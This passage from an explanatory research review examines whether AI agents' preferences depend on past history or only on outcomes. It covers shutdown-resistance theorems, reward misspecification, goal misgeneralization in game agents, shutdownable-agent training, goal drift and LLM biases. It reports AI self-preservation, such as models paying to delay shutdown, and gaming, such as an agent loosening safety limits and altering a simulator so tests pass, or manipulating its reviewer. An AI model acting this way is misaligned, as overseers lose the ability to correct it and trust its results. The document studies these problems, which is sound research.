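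| Utility depends on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Share that favors surviving | Tendency to stay alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| actions and observations | $4^{49}$ | $4^{49}$ | 1/2 | none |
| observations | 1 | $4^{49}$ | all but about 1 in $3 \times 10^{29}$ | strong |
| rewards for states | 1 | 16 | 16/17 | moderate |

The figure of 16 is too high. The agent flips exactly one pixel at each of the 50 steps, so it can finish only with one of the 8 images that differ from the first in an even number of pixels. This lowers the share to 8/9 but doesn't change the order of the three cases.

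Moving from states to observation histories therefore makes the tendency much stronger, and adding the agent's actions to those histories removes it. So even if Yudkowsky's critics have misread him and his agents care about how the whole world unfolds, his worry that agents will resist shutdown remains. For that worry, whether utility is defined over states or histories matters less than whether it depends on the agent's own actions or only on what happens in the world.

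The first row gives little reassurance about Byrnes's planner, though. It describes a typical function among all those that assign a value to every small action. A system that gets a small bonus for honesty and otherwise values only the number of paperclips also has a utility function over actions and observations, but it would usually have good reason to stay switched on.

Turner's counts also give equal weight to every shuffled version of a function. If training favors simple goals, the counts don't give probabilities, because a shuffled function may take far more information to describe than the original.

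Chess programs provide some evidence that keeping options open can help even without a sensible goal. The computer scientists Beal and Smith described this effect in a program that assigned random values to positions. Versions that searched more moves ahead consistently beat versions that searched fewer, and they tended to give their pieces more freedom to move. If scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75 and the best of thirty averages 0.97, so a position with more available moves tends to score higher. A version that searches only one move ahead doesn't tend to favor such positions.

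Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption that agents are optimal. They studied decision rules ranging from optimal to random and found that many are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing their settings can redirect them to different outcomes. They proved that retargetability is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies.

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the pixel example. He stood by the mathematics but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it treats a reward function as an agent's goal. Training usually uses the reward to adjust the network, and the finished network need not represent or pursue the reward. Real policies also aren't optimal. The table therefore shows what would follow if an agent had a certain kind of goal, but it doesn't show which kind training produces.

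### When the objective is slightly wrong

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine what happens if a very capable agent maximizes a fixed objective about outcomes. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them. An outcome may be a whole sequence of observations, so the definition covers observation histories as well as final states.

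The designer has a true reward function $r^*$ but can give the agent only an imperfect substitute, $\hat r$. The agent knows its environment and maximizes $\hat r$. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- The best policy that uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, falls over and does no further harm.
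- The best result from maximizing a reward function that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes, with full knowledge of the environment. A superintelligent robot might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable.

They assume the second baseline is much worse than the first, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Under these conditions, the agent is dangerous because it is competent. Their example is an agent that runs software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

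The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about $r^*$ that $\hat r$ must contain to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward in the second baseline. $D$ measures, in bits, how different two biased coins are when their chances of heads are its two arguments. The factor $1/p$ appears because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so must identify many good ones.

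If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and the other number is 0.01, $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If $p$ is one in a billion, the minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which a company could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. The practical conclusion depends on those estimates as much as on the theorem.

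It also depends on a strong assumption about values. In the theorem, learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, however similar. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the factor $1/p$ can remain just as large, for example if the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a group are attainable together. They leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. People do generalize widely. Someone who hates blackouts in one city can be expected to hate them in another, so this is probably the assumption to test first.

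A third, more encouraging result is that however little information the designer can convey, there is usually some objective that, when optimized to some limited degree, does better than the best uninformed policy. Developers already limit optimization by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest letting the agent keep learning what the designer wants, which falls outside their theorems because those assume a fixed objective.

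The theorems assume an agent that already has a consequentialist objective, so they don't show that strong optimization leads to one. Marklund and colleagues note that a trained system with fixed parameters isn't explicitly maximizing anything. They also explain why developers are tempted to give agents consequentialist objectives. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how, but rewarding the right actions requires knowing what they are.

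### What training rewards

Language models first learn by predicting human text, which favors doing what people would do. Developers then train them further, increasingly on tasks such as mathematics and programming where software can check the result. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that this second kind of training selects for success by any means, including lying and cheating when the checks are faulty.

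Byrnes uses made-up figures for a difficult proof to illustrate the balance between imitation and training on results. An untrained model would produce the proof with probability $10^{-50}$, a model trained on text with probability 0.1 percent, and a model further trained on checked results with probability 30 percent. On these figures, training on text multiplies the probability by $10^{47}$, or about 156 bits, and the further training multiplies it by 300, or about 8 bits. He therefore thought in 2025 that the models' behavior still came mostly from imitation, and expected the danger to grow as developers relied more on results.

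He also considers the argument that training must eventually produce systems that care only about results, because those get the most reward. He thinks the argument has force if the reward depends only on what a system visibly does, because a system that avoids lying then earns the same reward as one that avoids getting caught. But he believes the human brain produces compassion with a different kind of reward, and that engineers might learn to imitate it, though nobody has yet shown how.

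Training can reward approved steps instead of results. Suppose a reviewer scores each change to a program before anyone runs the tests. An agent that weakens a test to make it pass then loses points, whereas training on results alone would reward it. But suppose the agent can also use one step to make the reviewer more lenient, losing 1 point now and gaining half a point on each of the next ten steps. This gains it 4 points overall, so it has a reason to manipulate the reviewer if training maximizes the total score, but not if training adjusts each step only by that step's own score. The drawback is that the agent learns little beyond what its reviewer can recognize as a good step.

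Developers can also write down rules of conduct. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Most of the document favors judgment over strict rules, but it lists a few "hard constraints", such as never helping to create biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These constraints limit Claude's own actions rather than giving it outcomes to promote. Claude must not help create such weapons, but it isn't told to do whatever would stop others from creating them. Claude can always satisfy all the constraints at once by refusing.

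A written rule doesn't guarantee that a model will acquire the matching preference, any more than a reward guarantees a matching goal. But in the constitution, Anthropic clearly asks Claude to keep a hard constraint even if doing so now means that somebody will predictably retrain Claude to break one later. An agent that wanted as few violations as possible over time would break the constraint once to prevent the rest, just as Ann would tell one lie to prevent two if all lies counted equally.

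## What do agents trained by reinforcement learning in games reveal?

Since training may not produce the intended goal, researchers have to infer an agent's actual goal from its behavior. Games suit this work because an experimenter can return an agent to exactly the same position thousands of times.

### Two routes to the same state

One test is to bring an agent to the same external state by two routes, offer it the same options, and see whether it chooses differently. For example, a robot might reach a junction through a red or a blue corridor, then turn left to a battery or right to a toolbox. If it cares only about where it ends up and what it has there, it should turn the same way whichever corridor it came through, unless it values the two outcomes equally.

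A difference doesn't prove that the robot cares about its route, because there are other explanations.

| Explanation | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memory | The robot still holds a plan it made in the red corridor | Change one remembered item at a time |
| Beliefs inferred from the route | Batteries near red corridors are usually flat | Show the robot that the battery is full |
| A hidden clock | The red corridor takes ten steps longer, so less time remains | Make the corridors equally long |
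| Randomness | The robot turns left half the time whichever way it came | Repeat the test many times |

If a robot turns at random and we compare one run from each corridor, it will seem to respond to the route half the time. Over 100 runs from each corridor, the number of left turns will rarely differ by more than 14 between the two corridors.

Memory is an unusual confound because an agent can't respond to its past without some record of it. Copying the robot's whole memory from one run into the other would also transfer its choice, whatever its preferences. The experimenter therefore has to find out which remembered item affects the choice, and whether that item is a fact about the world or one of the robot's goals.

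Many game-playing agents can't respond to the route. A *feedforward* network computes its action from the current input alone, so identical inputs give identical action probabilities. Such an agent passes the test by design, whatever it values. The test is informative only for agents with memory, such as recurrent networks, whose memory is called a *hidden state*.

An agent can also use its environment as memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) defines artifacts as observations that carry information about the past, and proves that they reduce how much an agent must store to represent its history. Footprints in the red corridor would be an example. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), recurrent and feedforward agents both learned to measure time, the recurrent ones by counting in their hidden units and the feedforward ones through their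 own movements. An experimenter therefore has to check that the two routes lead to the same external state, including the agent's position and any marks it has left.

### Walking in circles to think

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on levels with four boxes. The network received a reward of −0.1 for every step, 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

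Despite the penalty for each step, the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. The researchers recorded 13,702 such circles on levels of medium difficulty, and most began in the first five steps. For an agent that cares only about the final state, a penalized circle is a loss unless the agent gains something from it. The network seems to have gained a better plan by using the extra steps to keep planning.

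To track the network's plan, the researchers trained simple models, called *probes*, to predict from its hidden state which way it would push each box. On an accuracy scale where 100 is perfect, the probes scored 51 at the start of a circle and 68 at comparable moments without one. Accuracy then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 otherwise. Since finishing earns a reward of at least 10, a four-step circle makes up for the reward it loses if it raises the chance of finishing by 4 percentage points.

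Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers froze the game for the first six steps, so that the network could compute but not move, about 75 percent of the early circles disappeared. They also retrained the network with an added option to wait, which was penalized less than moving. The retrained network replaced many of its circles with waiting, but the total number of steps it spent circling or waiting stayed about the same.

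The researchers also ran something close to the two-route test. Whenever the network was about to walk a circle, they instead froze the game for as many steps as the circle would have taken. Either way, the board ended up the same and the network had the same number of steps to compute. In at least 60 percent of levels, it then made the same moves as it had after walking the circle for at least 30 steps, the median length of a solution in the training levels. In the other levels, the different images it received may have changed its plan, or there may have been several good solutions.

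A reward for solving the puzzle is consistent with these circles, provided the state includes the network's plan. The plan counts as a belief rather than a preference, even though the network computed it instead of observing it. A preference for circling itself doesn't fit, because free thinking time shouldn't then have removed most of the circles. Such a preference could still explain some of the remaining quarter. One could test this by counting circles in levels where the probe decodes a complete and correct plan from the first step.

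Later research supports the view that standing still would work just as well for the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers made the same type of network stay still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, and its plan improved in every layer. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found where the network stores its future moves. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes those that run into obstacles.

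The network also circles until time runs out when a level has become unsolvable. This needs no special explanation, because every move in the original game carries the same penalty and there is no way to wait, so circling is no worse than any other walk.

### Going right, or getting to the right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used feedforward networks in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so the two-route test doesn't apply to their agents. But their experiments bear on whether an agent aims to reach a particular place or follows a rule about how to move.

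In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put coins in random places, the agent generally ignored them and ran to the end.

The agent might have learned to keep moving right, to get as far right as possible, or to reach the wall. To test whether it was trying to reach the wall, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so the wall was not its destination.

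The training method also produces a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have concluded that the goal was to reach a place, although the agent's behavior followed a direction.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The researchers suggest that the agent's small advantage comes from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

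These results fit both a rule of moving right and a preference for being further right. A ring-shaped level would distinguish the two, because running right would lead back to the start. An agent that values moving right would keep circling, while one that values particular positions would have no reason to go past the best position if it could stop there.

### The corner and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. A rule such as "go up and right" fits less well here than in CoinRun, because a path through a random maze often leads down or left first. A preference for being in the corner predicts such detours.

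Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During training, the cheese had always been in a five-by-five region at the top right. They examined which way the network went in about 5,000 mazes at the square where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner divide. It went to the cheese in about 71 percent of them. Three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, predicted its choice with 82 percent accuracy.

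Discounting could explain why the network favored cheese that was fewer steps away. But straight-line distance mattered even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so a fixed, discounted ranking of cheese and corner doesn't fully describe the network. It seems to have two destinations, and seeing cheese nearby makes it more likely to choose the cheese. A direct test would put the cheese just behind a wall, where it is close in a straight line but many steps away.

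The researchers also changed one of 32,768 numbers halfway through the network's computation, which often made it ignore the cheese and walk to the part of the maze corresponding to that number. This is further evidence that the network steers towards places.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. The screen displays the keys it holds, so even a network without memory can respond to how many it has collected. Its behavior doesn't show whether it values having keys or picking them up. If a trapdoor took its keys and scattered them through the maze again, an agent that values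 having keys would avoid the trapdoor, while one that values picking them up would keep using it.

More varied training can prevent such mistaken goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level later found coins wherever they were placed.

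In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that agents given standard training in mazes kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels. This happens because pursuing the wrong goal barely lowers an agent's average return when few levels distinguish the two goals. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and only one level in a thousand distinguishes them, the average loss is at most 0.001. The researchers therefore had an algorithm favor levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return. The strongest version, which knew the best return for each level, worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. These agents were feedforward too, so the results show which objects and places they learn to seek, but not whether they care about their past.

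### Preferences only between histories of the same length

The owner of the Fabergé egg had no preference between some of her options, and Thornley argued that this needn't leave her worse off. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) applies the idea to AI systems that might resist being switched off. It proposes training agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers a short history with two coins to a short history with one, but has no preference between any short history and any long one. An agent counts as preferring one option if it always picks it, and as having no preference if it picks between the options at random.

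Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested this on a small grid with coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent steps on a button. Without the button, the best coin the agent can reach is worth 2, and with it, 3. The agent plays the same grid many times, and the reward for a coin worth $c$ in run $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}.$$

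Here $N$ is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of this length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of this length, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. If the agent's first two runs were long, the multiplier for the third is 0.9 if it is long and about 1.11 if it is short. The agent therefore earns more by varying the length, but it can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier runs. Its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect the best coin it can reach.

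The researchers measured *neutrality*, which is 1 if the agent chooses the two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They also measured *usefulness*, the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Agents with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for agents with an ordinary reward.

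Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them on 200 new grids. Neutrality was about 0.75, equivalent in a single grid to choosing one length 79 percent of the time, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. Usefulness was 0.74, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 for the ordinary agents, perhaps because acting at random kept the new agents from memorizing the training grids. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that usefulness is measured relative to the length of the run. If an agent can collect at most 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, it can choose the length by a fair coin toss and have perfect usefulness while averaging 3 instead of 4.

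As with the egg's owner, no utility function over outcomes alone (here, coins and run length) fits the intended pattern, because a long run would need the same utility as two short runs, one of which is better than the other. A utility function that also depends on which coins were available would fit, as it did for the polite guest.

The pattern doesn't require the agents to care about the route either. If the final state includes a clock, it contains both the coins collected and the length of the run. The agents on the first grid collected different coins depending on whether they had pressed the button, but their observations include whether the button is still there, so they didn't need to remember pressing it.

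The same team's updated account, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on written choices between short and long runs, both chose each length about half the time on new tasks. The researchers then offered them a way to make a later shutdown more likely that would lower the score for every length. For example, a model might score 4 in a short run and 10 in a long one, with equal chances of each. Giving up 1 point in either case raises the chance of the long run to 90 percent and the expected score from 7 to 8.4, so a model that maximizes expected score accepts. A model that ignores the chances of different lengths refuses, because its score would fall from 4 to 3 in the short run and from 10 to 9 in the long one.

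| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly changed the models' choices in situations it hadn't covered, but an average probability of 0.23 or 0.30 is still well short of never paying.

In further tests, Qwen favored delaying shutdown when that improved its score for every length, and was close to indifferent when delaying did not lower its score. This fits a lack of preference about length. Llama tended to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length. This looks more like a conduct preference against interfering. A further test could distinguish the two explanations by making the later shutdown the default, so that the model has to interfere to bring it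 forward. A model with a preference against interfering should leave the later shutdown in place, even when bringing it forward would improve its score for every length.

Because these agents trained without memory of earlier runs, it is also unclear whether they would keep choosing at random if they could remember them. This is easy to test in a language model by adding a record of its previous choices to the prompt. If it chose a short run after a record of long ones and a long run after a record of short ones, its choice would depend on its history, even though the options were the same.

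## Do language models' choices depend on how a situation came about?

An experimenter can easily vary a language model's past by writing it in the prompt. For the two-route test, two prompts can describe different histories and end with the same options. As with the robot's corridors, the difficulty is that a history may also give the model information.

Suppose a model reads that a company has spent 80 on a failing project and recommends finishing it. This recommendation would reflect a concern for history only if it came from a preference for not wasting the money already spent. The model may instead infer that managers who spent so much had good reasons to expect success, or it may imitate human writing, in which people often keep funding failing projects because of what they have already spent.

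### Sunk costs

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment on *escalation of commitment*, the tendency to keep investing in a failing venture because of earlier investments. OpenAI's o4-mini played an executive dividing $20 million between two divisions of a company, five years after one of them had received $10 million. The model had made the first investment in half of the 2,000 trials, and a predecessor had made it in the rest.

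People in the original experiment gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model gave slightly less to a failing division it had chosen itself than to one a predecessor had chosen, averaging $4.65 million compared with $5.18 million. This small gap may not be an effect of history, because the model's present situation also differed. When it had made the first choice, the prompt included a warning that its job depended on sound judgment.

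The same model behaved very differently when it played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than two decades. Over 2,000 trials, it gave that division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget. But the character also held stock options in the division's success, feared for their job and had a child's college fees to pay. Barkett and colleagues did not test these stakes without the long history, so the model may have been portraying someone with a financial interest in the division's recovery.

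In a third experiment, two copies of the model discussed the investment. They kept backing the failing division in 99 percent of trials when they decided as equals, and in 46 percent when one only advised the other. This result is hard to trust because the average share of the money that went to one of the divisions is reported as 0.46 and 0.99 for the two groups but 0.49 overall, when it should be about 0.73. The experiment also had no comparison with an investment that somebody else had chosen.

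*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It compared responses from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B to prompts with and without a sentence about money already invested. Across 12 versions of the test, with 160 responses in each, the sentence never changed the share of decisions to continue by more than 1.9 percentage points. The corresponding figure for people is about 35 points.

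However, Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective. A model that put a value of 5 on redeeming past spending would still stop if stopping was otherwise better by 20. Detecting such a preference would require scenarios in which the two options are otherwise nearly equal.

Other evidence is mixed. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. But *CogBias* (2026) reports that Malberg and colleagues found that models recommend continuing failing projects when the prompt mentions sunk costs, even if the expected value favors stopping. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) reports 30,000 tests on 20 models, covering 30 biases. The findings could differ partly because some scenarios favor stopping more clearly than others.

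### The same outcome as a gain or a loss

In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One program saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Most people choose the certain option. But when the same programs are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain under the first and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die under the second, most people choose the gamble.

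Bose found almost no such effect in gpt-oss-120B when the prompt presented the problem as a routine task. The model nearly always took the certain option, and the wording changed its choices by only 2 percentage points. When the prompt named the framing experiment, the model took the certain option 99 percent of the time with the gain wording and 38 percent with the loss wording. That 62-point gap is larger than the roughly 50 points found in people. The gap was 79 points in an invented scenario, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook figures. It may have been reproducing the pattern it had learned such experiments show.

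The gap in the routine version could also be small because the model chose the certain option so often that the wording could make little difference. But when the prompt gave the model a skeptical personality, the model chose the certain option only about half the time, and a human-like gap still didn't appear. The gap was 4 points in the textbook scenario and −14 in the invented one.

Other models do respond to wording without such a hint. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models could read some of seven cards containing extra information before they chose. Reading the cards narrowed the gap between choices under gain and loss wording in most models, as expected if they had been using the wording to fill in missing facts. But the gap rarely fell within the study's 10-point threshold, and in two models it was larger when they could read more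 cards. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) suggests that models acquire these biases along with human language, which would make imitation part of the explanation.

These experiments vary how a prompt describes the options, not the events that led to them. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), for example, one prompt gives the chance that an action will lead to a good result and another gives the chance that it won't, but the events are the same in both. None of these studies assigned a model one item and then offered to exchange it for another, which would be closer to the experiments with mugs.

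### Acting and letting things happen

*Omission bias* is the tendency to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested it in *OMIT the Action* with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and a friend can end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects.

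| "Have your friend euthanize the deer?" | "Stop your friend?" | What happens to the deer |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | it dies quickly in both versions |
| no | yes | it goes on suffering in both versions |
| no | no | it suffers in the first version and dies in the second |
| yes | yes | it dies in the first version and suffers in the second |

A model that cares only about what happens to the deer should give opposite answers, unless it values the two outcomes equally. Eight models answered "no" both times in 6 to 55 percent of the pairs, averaging 30 percent. Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average was 12 percent on the dilemmas they left out, so 30 percent shouldn't be taken as the rate for moral questions in general.

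Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most models lean towards answering "no" whatever the question, in addition to favoring inaction. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a bias towards "no" would look like a preference for inaction. Asking whether the driver will *let* the friend go ahead would distinguish the two biases, because doing nothing would then mean answering "yes".

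Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 22 dilemmas, then ran two follow-up experiments with 474 and 491 people. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In everyday dilemmas from Reddit, the bias between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

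The models were more biased than people, so imitation of human text doesn't explain these results well. Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did one trained further on data from psychology experiments. Chatbot training may therefore have produced a conduct preference against intervening, or just a habit of giving cautious answers.

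The effect of different prompts suggests that any such preference isn't very firm. Lee and colleagues gave the same eight models four kinds of extra instruction.

| Instruction | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Opposite answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| state a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| answer, argue against the answer, then decide | 40% | 5% | 54% |
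| answer, imagine the reverse default, then decide | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The models were more consistent when they reasoned before answering and less consistent when they committed to an answer first. But some of the improvement in the second row had a downside, because the models also became more likely to recommend intervening in both versions.

### Goals that change during long tasks

The histories in these tests are a few sentences long. A working agent builds up a much longer history, and its earlier actions can lead it to depart from the goal in its instructions, which researchers call *goal drift*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal was to minimize its portfolio's carbon emissions, but its instructions were to maximize profits first, until the fund reached a target. It was then supposed to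 sell its polluting stocks, however long the first phase had lasted.

The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds and compared the agents with others that had pursued low emissions from the start. For example, if an agent finished with 40 percent of its portfolio in polluting stocks and the comparison agent finished with 5 percent, its drift through inaction was 0.35. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old stocks.

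All four models drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones of the wrong kind. This resembles the mug owners' reluctance to trade. But the comparison agents started with no stocks, so the two groups differed in what they owned as well as in their histories.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with an equally long meaningless message. Most of the drift disappeared, so the agents weren't simply losing track of distant instructions. When they replaced the agents' own earlier responses with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced responses. The agents seemed to copy the pattern of their apparent past behavior. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

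Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the research with newer models and 10 seeds per experiment. The goal was now profit, and messages from stakeholders urged the agents to care about the environment instead. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from an older one that had already drifted, Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

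In another test, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make it look as if the goal had always been low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to pursuing low emissions, as did a version of Claude that reasons before it acts.

Some of this may be reasonable inference, because a model whose transcript contradicts its instructions has to guess which one reflects what its users want. GPT-5-mini stopped drifting when its instructions explicitly said to reinvest the money held in its existing stocks, so its earlier mistake was probably a misunderstanding. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation in other cases, where agents identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly but still failed to sell their old stocks.

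The effect also depends on the task. When the agents had to put patients in order in a simulated emergency room, most agents that took over from a model that had drifted recovered fully. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), programming agents were much more likely to break a rule that opposed security or privacy than a rule that supported them. Both accumulated context and the models' existing values contributed to the drift.

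*When Context Changes* (2026) comes closest to a two-route test. Models received either the full history of a changing situation or a summary of its final state, in one version padded to match the history's length. With the full history, GPT-5 and DeepSeek each gave the best answer to 92 of 96 prompts, Gemini to 95 and Claude Sonnet to 88. So when a task has a clearly best answer, these models can usually find it without being misled by outdated information. But such tasks test whether a model has the right beliefs about the present, not what it would do if two options were equally good apart from how they came about.

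The form in which a model sees its past results can affect its choices, even when the information stays available. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) describes agents that choose candidates for testing and tend to stay close to earlier ones. When the researchers removed past results from the prompt but left a statistical tool that had learned from them, the agents explored more widely, with mixed effects on performance. Staying close to earlier candidates may help when good candidates resemble each other, so it needn't reflect a preference for what the agents had already tried.

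### One utility function for stated preferences

*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead directly asks models what they would choose in many scenarios and checks whether a single utility function fits their stated preferences. It reports that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

A good fit doesn't show whether capable models care only about outcomes or also about the histories that led to them. Suppose a model would finish a project it had started but drop an identical one it had inherited. If the only survey question is whether it prefers a finished project or $5 million saved, the model has to give one answer, and its answers can fit a utility function perfectly. The survey can't detect that the model's choice depends on who started the project, because the questions never vary that detail.

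To detect path dependence, researchers would have to ask about the same outcomes after different histories and compare the resulting utilities. Asking about "a finished project that you started" wouldn't reveal it, because a utility function over histories would fit the model just as well.

The answers may also depend on irrelevant details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices can change when the labels change from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They were criticizing earlier tests of moral judgment, not fitted utilities in particular, but the problem could affect any survey that doesn't vary its labels.

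Models' stated goals also don't always match their behavior. Some of Menon and colleagues' agents recognized the right goal but failed to pursue it. In Arike and colleagues' experiments, however, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal, so what a model says about its goals is still useful evidence.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models showed less omission bias in all three families that Lee and colleagues compared. The share of pairs with two "no" answers fell from 55 to 30 percent in Gemma, from 49 to 11 percent in Llama and from 27 to 17 percent in Qwen. But newer models weren't always less biased. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" twice in 18 percent of pairs and GLM-4.6 in 25 percent, compared with 6 percent for the older GPT-4o. Yet Cheung and colleagues found a strong bias in GPT-4o, so the choice of dilemmas and the form of the question may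 matter as much as the model.

The trolley problem shows how a trend can depend on the way researchers count. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it with a lever, killing one person, or, in another version, pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* put each question to two models 1,000 times. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever 41.5 percent of the time and never approved of pushing the man. o1-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, approved of pulling the lever 99.2 percent of the time and of pushing the man 40.1 percent of the time.

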